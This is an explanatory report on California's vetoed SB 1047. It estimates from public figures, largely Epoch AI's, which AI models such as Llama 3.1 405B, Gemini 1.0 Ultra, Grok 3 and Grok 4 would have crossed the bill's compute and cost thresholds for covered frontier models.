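# Which AI models would have fallen under California's SB 1047

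## The compute and cost triggers in SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have put safety duties on the companies training the largest AI models. The state legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million at cloud rental prices. Developers rarely publish either number, so judging which models would have qualified depends on outside estimates.

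On those estimates, no model released in 2024 qualified. The first clear case is xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists it as the first model in its dataset trained with more than 10^26 operations. Several other 2025 models are uncertain cases, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

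None of Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 models reach California's line of 10^26 operations, though this is slightly weaker than proof that no model did. In its list of models above 10^25 operations, the largest 2024 releases that Epoch AI could estimate used about 3.8 × 10^25. The list also includes OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, and the video generators Sora and Veo 2, but gives no figures for them. Epoch AI thinks o1 probably builds on a model at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, but o1's total remains unknown.

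### The statutory test

The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final version sent to the governor, defined a "covered model" as one that met both a compute trigger and a cost trigger. Its training had to use more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and that quantity of computing had to cost more than $100 million. The cost was the amount "reasonably assessed by the developer" using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training.

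A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. The bill counted the total over a training run, so it made no difference whether a developer used many chips for a month or fewer chips for a year. The definition also did not weight operations by their precision, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers counted as much as multiplying two 32-bit numbers.

The cost trigger counted only the computing used in training, not salaries, data or the purchase of chips. A developer with its own data centre would still have priced the run as if it had rented the machines. Because the calculation used prices from the start of training, a fall in rental prices during the run would not have exempted a model. The definition did not specify whose rental prices to average, or for what length of contract, so two honest developers could have reached somewhat different figures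 for the same run. An outside estimate of this cost is therefore a guess at what a developer could reasonably have claimed.

At a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, so a model would reach both triggers at once. At higher prices, every model over the compute trigger is also over the cost trigger, and the cost trigger excludes no models. At lower prices, some models exceed the compute trigger but not the cost trigger, and the size of that range depends on cloud prices.

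Fine-tuning a covered model also created a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million at cloud prices.

This definition did not include a model's capabilities, although an earlier draft had also covered models of comparable performance. That omission was close to the centre of the governor's objection. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. The bill's supporters in the legislature saw the high thresholds as a merit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), analysing a June draft with the same two triggers, estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the compute needed. It answered complaints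 about the burden partly by pointing out that only models costing over $100 million would be affected. It is therefore unsurprising that the 2024 models fall short, since the legislature was aiming at the next generation.

### Which duties could have reached which models

The bill contained no effective date, so California's default rule would have applied. Under the California Legislature's *Government Code section 9600*, an ordinary statute takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day period from enactment. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, one day before the signing deadline. If he had signed it on the deadline, the 90 days would have ended on 29 December, and the act would have taken effect on 1 January 2025. The California State Senate's *2024 Senate Legislative Deadlines* (2024) gives the same date for that year's statutes.

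The law firm Gibson Dunn gave 1 January 2026 instead in *Regulating the Future*, most likely because several provisions, including the audits and the main penalties, carried that later date. But the bill applied it only to those provisions, not to the whole chapter. The 2025 date looks right, though it is inferred from the general rule.

SB 1047 imposed duties on developers at two stages. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, build the ability to shut the model down fully, and write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted version. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep detailed records of the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. Critical harms included mass casualties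 from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable.

Both batches of duties would have applied to a model that began training on or after 1 January 2025. If a model was already in training on that date, the deadline for the first batch had passed, but the developer would still have had to meet the second before release. Grok 3 was almost certainly in this position, since a run of that size takes months and xAI released the model in February. The bill did not exempt models already on the market, and some duties, such as an annual statement of compliance to the Attorney General, recurred for as long as a model stayed in use. A covered model from 2024 might therefore have come under those continuing duties, though no 2024 model appears to have crossed the compute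 trigger.

Whether a model was covered depended on how much computing its training used, which nobody knows for certain until training ends. But developers would have had to meet the first duties before training began. In practice, a developer would have had to rely on its plans for the training run, and one planning to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations would have had good reason to consider carefully whether it might continue training.

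Three more provisions would have taken effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of covered models would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The Attorney General could have sought civil penalties for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties would have been capped at 10 percent of the cloud cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $15 million and $45 million for a $150 million training run, so a developer's cost estimate would have mattered for penalties as well as for the threshold. The dollar amounts in the definition of a covered model would also have begun to rise each year with California's consumer price index. Inflation of 3 percent would have raised the cost trigger from $100 million to $103 million, a small change compared with the uncertainty in cost estimates.

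SB 1047 would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and annually afterwards, resetting the compute trigger and the compute threshold for fine-tuning. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed the date, the 10^26 trigger would have stayed in force until it acted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted the agency to be able to lower or raise the trigger, because a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day prove dangerous, and in five years models trained with 10^26 might look harmless beside others a thousand times larger.

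Only the legislature could change the $100 million cost trigger. The agency could have removed models from the law by raising the compute trigger to any level, but lowering it would often have brought in few new ones. With a trigger of 10^25 operations, a model just over the line would have been covered only if computing cost more than $10 per 10^18 operations, ten times the price at which 10^26 operations cost $100 million. The committee noted a version of this problem, saying that lawmakers might have to step in if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million while models of that size proved capable of critical harms.

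### Estimating the two numbers from outside

Outsiders have two basic ways to work out training compute. One counts the operations from the size of the model and its data:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words (or of other data) that it learns from. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the six comes from. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6 percent of the compute trigger. To reach the trigger on the same data, it would need about 1.7 trillion parameters. If the developer goes through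 the data more than once, the tokens count each time. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only part of its network for any given token, only the parameters active for that token count.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that training achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an early OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the chip's peak speed, and an assumed utilisation of 30 percent gives 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

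Large training runs typically achieve utilisation of 30 to 50 percent, and the figure assumed can determine whether a run near the compute trigger is estimated to exceed it. A run estimated at 8 × 10^25 operations assuming 30 percent utilisation would be estimated at 1.3 × 10^26 assuming 50 percent, which is above the 10^26 trigger. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to calculate compute from parameters and tokens when it can.

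Cost then follows from the same hardware figures:

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is one AI chip rented for one hour. ImageGPT's 2,500 chip-days are 60,000 GPU-hours, so at an illustrative price of $2 an hour the run would cost $120,000. The same formula can be used to estimate compute from cost. Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large, a French model, took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train, based on its approximate training cost and the rates of the cloud provider Scaleway. A developer's statement about training cost can therefore be evidence on both triggers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. This suggests the model fell below the cost trigger, whatever its exact compute, provided that his figure is close to what the same computing would have cost at cloud prices.

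### Epoch AI's database and its confidence labels

Most of the available estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Its public database covers more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI records the training compute a developer has published, or estimates it with one of the formulas above if the developer hasn't published it.

When there is too little information for either, Epoch AI may fall back on benchmark imputation, which infers a model's compute from its test scores. For each test, the method fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the unknown model's score. The final estimate is the median across tests. Epoch AI checked the method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6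 for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend a good deal on the extra computing they do when answering. The method also tends to overestimate the compute of newer models, because better training techniques raise scores without more compute.

Each database entry has a label indicating a 90 percent interval around the estimate. The first two columns here come from Epoch AI, and the others are calculated from them.

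| Label | Interval | Wholly above 10^26 if the estimate exceeds | Wholly below 10^26 if the estimate is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^24 |

These intervals are too wide to be taken literally. They would leave most of the leading models of 2024 and 2025 undecided, including some that almost certainly fell short. The labels are broad, and "Confident" includes cases in which the developer has reported everything and there is little room for error. A label also reflects the most uncertain of an entry's figures for compute, parameters and data, so the compute may be better known than the label suggests. Checking how Epoch AI reached a particular figure is better than applying the interval mechanically.

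The list of models above 10^25 operations uses the labels "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative", which do not correspond to the database's labels, even though both sets include "Speculative". Epoch AI's documentation for the database gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, but the list labels it Low-precision.

A harder problem is that Epoch AI's database and the bill may count compute differently. The database's main figure includes pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, but fine-tuning is recorded in a separate column. The bill defined fine-tuning only as further training of a model that was already covered. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers. The model was not covered after pre-training, so the reinforcement learning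 was not "fine-tuning" under the bill. The natural reading is that the two stages count together, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the compute trigger. No court ever had to decide this, but if that reading is right, a figure for pre-training alone can make a covered model appear not to be covered. That risk grows as developers use more compute in later stages.

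## Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 4 Behemoth: large models below the compute trigger

### Llama 3.1 405B

Among the large models of 2024, outsiders know most about the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July of that year. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gave both of the numbers that the counting formula needs: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of text. The model is "dense", meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token, so the formula applies without adjustment:

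6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 operations

Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which is 38 percent of the compute trigger. Epoch AI lists the same number, but it applied the same formula to Meta's inputs, so the agreement adds little evidence that the figure is correct.

Meta's hardware figures are a better check on its reported total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips and, at that scale, measured about 400 trillion operations per second from each, a utilisation of 41 percent. At that speed, the cluster would need about 67 days to reach the reported total. Meta describes a 54-day stretch of the training in which the chips spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful work. They would have performed roughly 2.8 × 10^25 operations in that period, so a run somewhat longer than 54 days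 would be consistent with Meta's total. The same cluster would have needed about 177 days of uninterrupted computing to reach 10^26.

Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations covers pre-training, but the bill probably counted later stages too. One of these stages trained the model to handle long documents, using about 800 billion more tokens. The formula gives 1.9 × 10^24 operations for this stage. That is an underestimate for long texts, because the compute needed to relate every token to the others grows with the square of the text's length. Even at three times the usual compute per token, though, the stage adds less than 6 × 10^24 operations.

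Six rounds of post-training followed. Meta says that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, took up to 9,000 steps, but does not say how much text each step covered. If every step used 16 million tokens, the largest batch in pre-training, six rounds would add about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, which is probably a large overestimate. Even with both additions, the total is below 5 × 10^25. The later stages would have had to use 6.2 × 10^25 operations, about 1.6 times as many as pre-training, to bring the model over the trigger.

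Meta would also have known from its plans that Llama 3.1 405B would fall well short of the compute trigger. It fixed a compute budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, then used small experiments to estimate the best model size for that budget. The result was 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what it built.

### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023 and opened to the public in February 2024, has the largest training compute estimate of any model available in 2024. Epoch AI puts it at 5.0 × 10^25 operations, half of the trigger, but this figure is much less certain than the one for Llama. Google's paper *Gemini* describes the hardware only as "a large fleet" of TPUv4 chips, Google's own AI processors, across several data centres.

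Epoch AI combined two kinds of evidence to estimate the training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The first was a hardware calculation, in which the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilisation were all partly guesses. A TPUv4 has a peak speed of 2.75 × 10^14 operations per second, and second-hand reports put the fleet at between 57,000 and 77,000 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, the smaller fleet would reach 5.0 × 10^25 operations after about three months and 10^26 after about six. The larger fleet would reach 10^26 in about four and a half months. Google has not said how long the run lasted, so the hardware evidence can't rule out a total above the trigger.

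The second kind of evidence was benchmark imputation, which infers training compute from test scores. The hardware calculation alone gave about 6 × 10^25, so the scores appear to have lowered the combined estimate slightly.

Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have crossed the trigger only if its true compute was more than twice Epoch AI's estimate. An error of that size would not be unusual, since benchmark imputation is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but only an underestimate would matter here. One forecast hints at an underestimate. Before the model came out, SemiAnalysis' *Google Gemini Eats the World* forecast that Google would reach five times GPT-4's pre-training compute by the end of 2023. Using Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, that would be 1.05 × 10^26, just over the trigger. But this was a forecast of Google's pace based on its chips, not a measurement of this model.

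Gemini 1.0 Ultra was probably trained with less compute than the trigger of 10^26 operations, but of the models available in 2024, it is the most likely to have crossed it. Even if it did, it would still be unclear whether its training cost enough for the bill to cover it.

### GPT-4, GPT-4o, Grok-2 and the rest of 2024

The next table compares the leading models. The estimates are Epoch AI's, and the last two columns are based on them. GPT-4 came out in 2023 but was the usual point of comparison while the legislature debated the bill.

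| Model | Public release | Estimated operations | Share of the trigger | Underestimate needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | February 2024 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% | 2.0 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | 2.6 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% | 3.3 times |
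| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | 4.8 times |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B have the same compute estimate, based on very different evidence. Epoch AI had to estimate GPT-4o's compute from test scores alone. Its 90 percent interval for this method's error runs from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 5.0, so GPT-4o's true compute could be 2.6 times the estimate. That is less likely because the method tends to overestimate newer models, but it can also underestimate them. When Epoch AI hid the known compute of Llama 3.1 405B and estimated it from scores, the result was 2.6 × 10^25, about a third too low.

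The estimate for xAI's Grok-2 is based on the training time, the available hardware and statements by the company and its owner, Elon Musk. Epoch AI labels it "High-precision". The GPT-4 estimate is based on second-hand reports of OpenAI's hardware and training time, which would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly five for the model to have reached the trigger. Other 2024 models with disclosed parameters and data were also below it. Epoch AI calculates 2.5 × 10^25 operations for ByteDance's Doubao-pro and 1.8 × 10^25 for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.

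OpenAI's o1 and the video generators Sora and Veo 2 have no compute estimates. They seem unlikely to have reached the trigger in 2024, though it is possible. Epoch AI infers that Sora and Veo 2 each used more than 10^25 operations, because they produce better video than Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than that. To reach the trigger, each would have needed over ten times Movie Gen's compute. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and the estimate for GPT-4o is right, o1 would have needed about 6.2 × 10^25 operations of additional training to reach the trigger, well over the amount used to train GPT-4o.

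The claim that no 2024 model qualified is less certain than the same claim about any single model, because it would be false if even one of the uncertain compute estimates were far too low. Epoch AI also searched only for publicly disclosed models. It reviewed releases from seven companies with enough hardware to train at this scale, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, then checked leaderboards for strong models from other developers. This search would miss a model that a developer trained but never disclosed, although SB 1047's first set of duties would have applied to it.

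### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth but, as far as anyone outside the company can tell, never released it. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), a post from April of that year, introduced it as a model still in training that had already served as a "teacher" for two smaller ones, Scout and Maverick. Meta gave it nearly two trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active for any one token, and described a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives:

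6 × (288 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 5.2 × 10^25 operations

Behemoth falls below the trigger if its compute is calculated from active parameters, whereas using all two trillion parameters would give 3.6 × 10^26, more than three times the trigger. Only the active parameters count because Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model, and the sub-networks, or "experts", that a token skips perform no arithmetic on it. In Maverick, for instance, a token goes to one shared expert and one of 128 others. Researchers ordinarily count compute in the same way. For example, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses active parameters when it compares the compute of published models.

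The number of tokens is less certain, because Meta's figure of 30 trillion described the data for the whole Llama 4 family. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news article on the release, gives 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. If Behemoth's count was in that range, its pre-training used between 3.8 × 10^25 and 6.9 × 10^25 operations. It would have needed about 58 trillion tokens to reach the trigger.

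Meta's hardware figures do not narrow down Behemoth's training compute much, because Meta did not say how long the run lasted. It trained the model on 32,000 chips at 390 trillion operations per second each. At that rate, training would reach 5.2 × 10^25 operations in about seven weeks and 10^26 in about three months. The chips worked with 8-bit numbers, which they can process faster than the 16-bit numbers used for Llama 3.1 405B, but each chip performed slightly fewer operations per second than in that earlier run. A commenter in the forum thread *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* estimated utilisation at only 20 percent, about half the earlier level, and also estimated a total of 5 × 10^25 operations.

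Meta also gave no compute figure for Behemoth's post-training, though it wrote that "large-scale reinforcement learning" had improved the model's reasoning and coding. If pre-training used 5.2 × 10^25 operations, reinforcement learning would have had to use nearly as many for the total to pass 10^26. That would have been a very large share for a model of this period, so Behemoth probably stayed below the trigger, though closer to it than Llama 3.1 405B.

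Most information about what happened to Behemoth afterwards comes from press reports based on unnamed sources. *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from May that Meta had postponed the release to "fall or later" because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July the *New York Times* reported that members of Meta's new superintelligence lab had discussed dropping Behemoth for a closed model (summarised in OODA Loop's *Meta's New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*). According to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, the newspaper's sources also said that Meta had finished training the model, found its performance disappointing and stopped testing it. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company had never released everything it developed.

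By August the team under Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had abandoned Behemoth and started a new model from scratch, according to another *New York Times* report relayed in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025). Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. *Life After Llama* notes that it was the company's first in a year. Meta did not publish its parameters.

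Epoch AI made its estimate during training and calls it preliminary. The final compute total may differ somewhat, and outsiders have had little opportunity to correct the estimate because Meta never released the model. The cancellation would not by itself have excluded Behemoth, because the bill's definition of a covered model did not depend on release.

### What people said in 2024 about existing models

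A campaign page supporting SB 1047, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said the bill applied only to models "larger than any in existence today". In July 2024, the law firm Foley & Lardner also found that no existing model fell within the bill's scope. It named Gemini Ultra as the most compute-intensive model to date, at 5 × 10^25 operations.

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argued in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that some of the largest models were already capable enough for harmful uses, and that a threshold which missed all of them was of doubtful value. Their table lists Gemini 1.5 at 5.0 × 10^25 operations. This appears to be the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra under the wrong name, since Epoch AI gives that figure for Ultra and only 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

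The claim about existing models was probably true of every model the public could use. But the agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gupta and colleagues took their Gemini figure from a 2024 compilation by researchers at Epoch AI, and Foley & Lardner's figure is identical to Epoch AI's. If Gemini 1.0 Ultra actually used more than twice the estimated compute, all of these sources were wrong. Also, nobody outside the companies could fully verify the campaign page's claim, because "in existence" includes models that developers had not announced.

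Epoch AI's figures suggest that the Assembly's privacy committee overestimated how far models were from the trigger. The committee estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the compute needed. By Epoch's figures, GPT-4, released more than a year earlier, had used a fifth of it, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra had used half. Foley & Lardner was more accurate in expecting models to pass 10^26 operations within a year. Grok 3, which xAI released seven months later, passed that level.

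## Grok 3 and Grok 4: the clearest covered models

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the compute trigger and about nine times its estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of the earlier models. The company's announcement, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), gives no total and claims only "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models". But xAI and Musk said enough about the chips and the training time for outsiders to check whether Epoch AI's figure is reasonable.

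### Grok 3's training compute

Grok 3's training compute can be checked against Grok-2's. Musk said that Grok 3's pre-training used ten times as much compute as Grok-2, according to Tom's Hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reports that xAI's researchers gave a range of 10 to 15 times at the launch. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-2 used 3.0 × 10^25 operations, which puts Grok 3 between 3.0 × 10^26 and 4.5 × 10^26. Even at the lower multiple, Grok 3 would fall to the trigger of 10^26 operations only if Grok-2 had used a third of its estimated compute.

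The other check uses the hardware. xAI brought Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, online over the Labor Day weekend at the start of September 2024, with 100,000 H100 chips, as Fortune (2024) reported. Pre-training finished in early January 2025, according to the account of the launch livestream in Teslarati (2025). That leaves about 120 days if training began as soon as the cluster was ready. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. xAI has not published its utilisation, but 40 percent is close to what Meta measured for Llama 3.1 405B on the same type of chip. Then:

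100,000 chips × 120 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 40% = 4.1 × 10^26 operations

This is slightly below Epoch AI's figure. Reaching that figure would require 45 percent utilisation or another two weeks of training. The next table shows how far each input would have to fall, with the other two unchanged, to bring Grok 3 down to the trigger.

| Input | Assumed value | Value that gives 10^26 operations |
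|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | 100,000 | 24,000 |
| Days of training | 120 | 29 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 10% |

No single error of this size seems likely. The number of chips is perhaps the weakest input, because Musk's claim that the cluster was online did not mean that all 100,000 chips were training Grok 3 from the start. Smaller errors could also add up. With 50,000 chips, 90 days and 25 percent utilisation, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, just under the trigger. But that would be only about three times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-2, so xAI's claim of a tenfold increase would also have to be badly wrong. The two checks are not fully independent, since both rely on xAI's own statements, and the company had an interest in making the run sound large.

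Epoch AI's estimate may be somewhat high, judging by a third figure. Buntz (2025), in *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3*, writes that the model "reportedly" used around 200 million GPU-hours, compared with 31 million for Llama 3.1 405B. If xAI got as many operations out of each GPU-hour as Meta did, Grok 3 used about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. To reach Epoch AI's 4.6 × 10^26 in 200 million GPU-hours, the chips would have had to run at 65 percent of their 16-bit peak, which is higher than large runs usually achieve. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, they would have needed only 32 percent of peak, but xAI has not said which it used. The 200 million figure is second-hand, so it isn't a strong reason to prefer the lower total. Grok 3 is well over the compute trigger by either estimate.

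It is also well over the $100 million cost trigger. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI assumes that an hour on a comparable chip costs between $1.50 and $3.00. At those prices, 200 million GPU-hours cost $300 million to $600 million. The run would have cost less than $100 million only if the price were below 50 cents an hour.

### When Grok 3's training began

Given the hardware figures, xAI must also have started training Grok 3 in 2024. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Even after xAI doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips, it would have taken about 15 days. A run of this size that ended in early January therefore began in December at the latest, and more likely in September, since xAI built Colossus to train Grok.

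Grok 3 would therefore have faced only one of the bill's two sets of duties, those due before release. The act would probably have taken effect on 1 January, and xAI launched the model on 17 February, so the company would have had just under seven weeks to comply. It would have had longer to prepare, because the governor would have signed the bill in September.

xAI had published a general risk management framework the week before it announced Grok 3. This might have helped with the bill's requirements, but the bill also required an assessment of the particular model.

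### Grok 4's compute and cost

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Epoch AI puts its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and in mid-2026 still described it as the largest known training run. The evidence is thinner than for Grok 3. At launch, xAI had not published a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its testing, or explained how it built the model, as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* notes.

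Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running all 200,000 chips in Colossus for 51 days. It based this estimate on what was known about Grok 3's training and assumed how much xAI had scaled it up. Any error in the Grok 3 figures could therefore carry over to Grok 4, and Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the chips' 8-bit peak as 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. If the chips performed 5 × 10^26 operations in 246 million hours, they ran at 29 percent of that peak, which is plausible, or 57 percent of their 16-bit peak, which would be unusually high. At the speed Meta measured for Llama 3.1 405B, the same hours would produce 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 would fall below the trigger only if the chips averaged less than about 11 percent of their 16-bit peak.

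Such low utilisation is less far-fetched for Grok 4 than for Grok 3, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. The model has to generate long answers one token at a time before it can learn from them, so the chips spend more time waiting for data. Epoch AI generally assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. If each stage took half of the 246 million chip-hours, the total would be between 8.8 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^26 operations. The low end is just under the trigger, but reaching it would require both stages to have run at the lowest utilisation Epoch AI considers. Pre-training would then have used only 6.6 × 10^25 operations, far less than any of the estimates for Grok 3.

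Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways. The first multiplied the H100-hours by a rental price, with a 90 percent interval of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, and gave a median of $490 million. The second treated xAI as the owner of the chips. Epoch AI estimated how quickly the chips would lose value as better hardware became available, then added the training run's share of that loss to the cost of electricity. This also gave a median of $490 million. Electricity is a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at its assumed prices of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

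Renting the chips would have cost roughly as much as owning them, which is some evidence that about $2 an hour was a reasonable price. This agreement does not confirm the 246 million hours, because both calculations start from that number. Only the rental calculation matters for SB 1047. By that calculation, Grok 4 would have cost less than $100 million only if the price had been below 41 cents an hour, or if Epoch AI had overestimated the hours by a factor of about five.

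### Claims of 10^27 operations

Some observers have suggested that xAI completed a training run of 10^27 operations, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls this dubious and says other estimates are closer to 10^26.

Musk may have encouraged the larger numbers. According to R&D World, he said that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", with a tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 would be 3 × 10^27 operations. At 40 percent utilisation, 200,000 H100s would need more than 14 months to perform that many, but Grok 4 came out less than five months after Grok 3.

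The second tenfold increase probably refers to reinforcement learning alone. xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), claims "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously" in a passage about reinforcement learning. That stage had been a much smaller part of training than pre-training, so a tenfold increase in it would not have multiplied total compute by ten.

The announcement says that xAI ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". xAI probably meant that this stage took about as much chip time as pretraining, in which case it would have involved far fewer operations. If it instead used as many operations as Epoch AI estimates for the whole of Grok 3, the two together would come to 9.2 × 10^26. But even at 20 percent utilisation, the top of Epoch AI's range for reinforcement learning, that would have required all 200,000 chips for 135 days, and only 142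 days passed between the two launches.

### Grok 4 and the fine-tuning route

Grok 4 is a useful test of the bill's fine-tuning route because xAI may have made it by giving Grok 3 more reinforcement learning. The announcement describes a large increase in pre-training for Grok 3 and an increase in reinforcement learning for Grok 4, which would fit both using the same pre-trained model, but it doesn't confirm this. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* and Transformer both mention pre-training for Grok 4, but neither makes clear whether it was a new run.

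If xAI started from Grok 3, which was already over both triggers, the fine-tuning thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million would have applied to the further training. At $2 an hour each, 200,000 chips cost $9.6 million a day, so the reinforcement learning would have passed $10 million in a little over a day.

The number of operations is less certain. If reinforcement learning took half of Epoch AI's 246 million H100-hours, a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent gives between 2.2 × 10^25 and 8.8 × 10^25 operations, and any utilisation above about 7 percent would have reached the fine-tuning threshold. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 from its estimate for Grok 4 gives about 4 × 10^25, also a little over the threshold, but this is weak evidence because it is a small difference between two very uncertain numbers. If xAI did mean that the two stages used equal numbers of operations,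 reinforcement learning would have exceeded the threshold many times over. So Grok 4 would probably have been a new covered model by this route, though by a much smaller margin than Grok 3 under the main test.

If Grok 4 had its own pre-training, the main test would have applied instead. A new pre-training run about as large as Grok 3's would have passed 10^26 operations by itself, so Grok 4 would have been covered even with very little reinforcement learning afterwards. Whether later training counts towards the total when pre-training falls short is a harder question, and it matters more for GPT-5. The only realistic way Grok 4 would not have been a new covered model is if xAI built it on Grok 3 using fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations. Grok 3 would still have been covered in that case.

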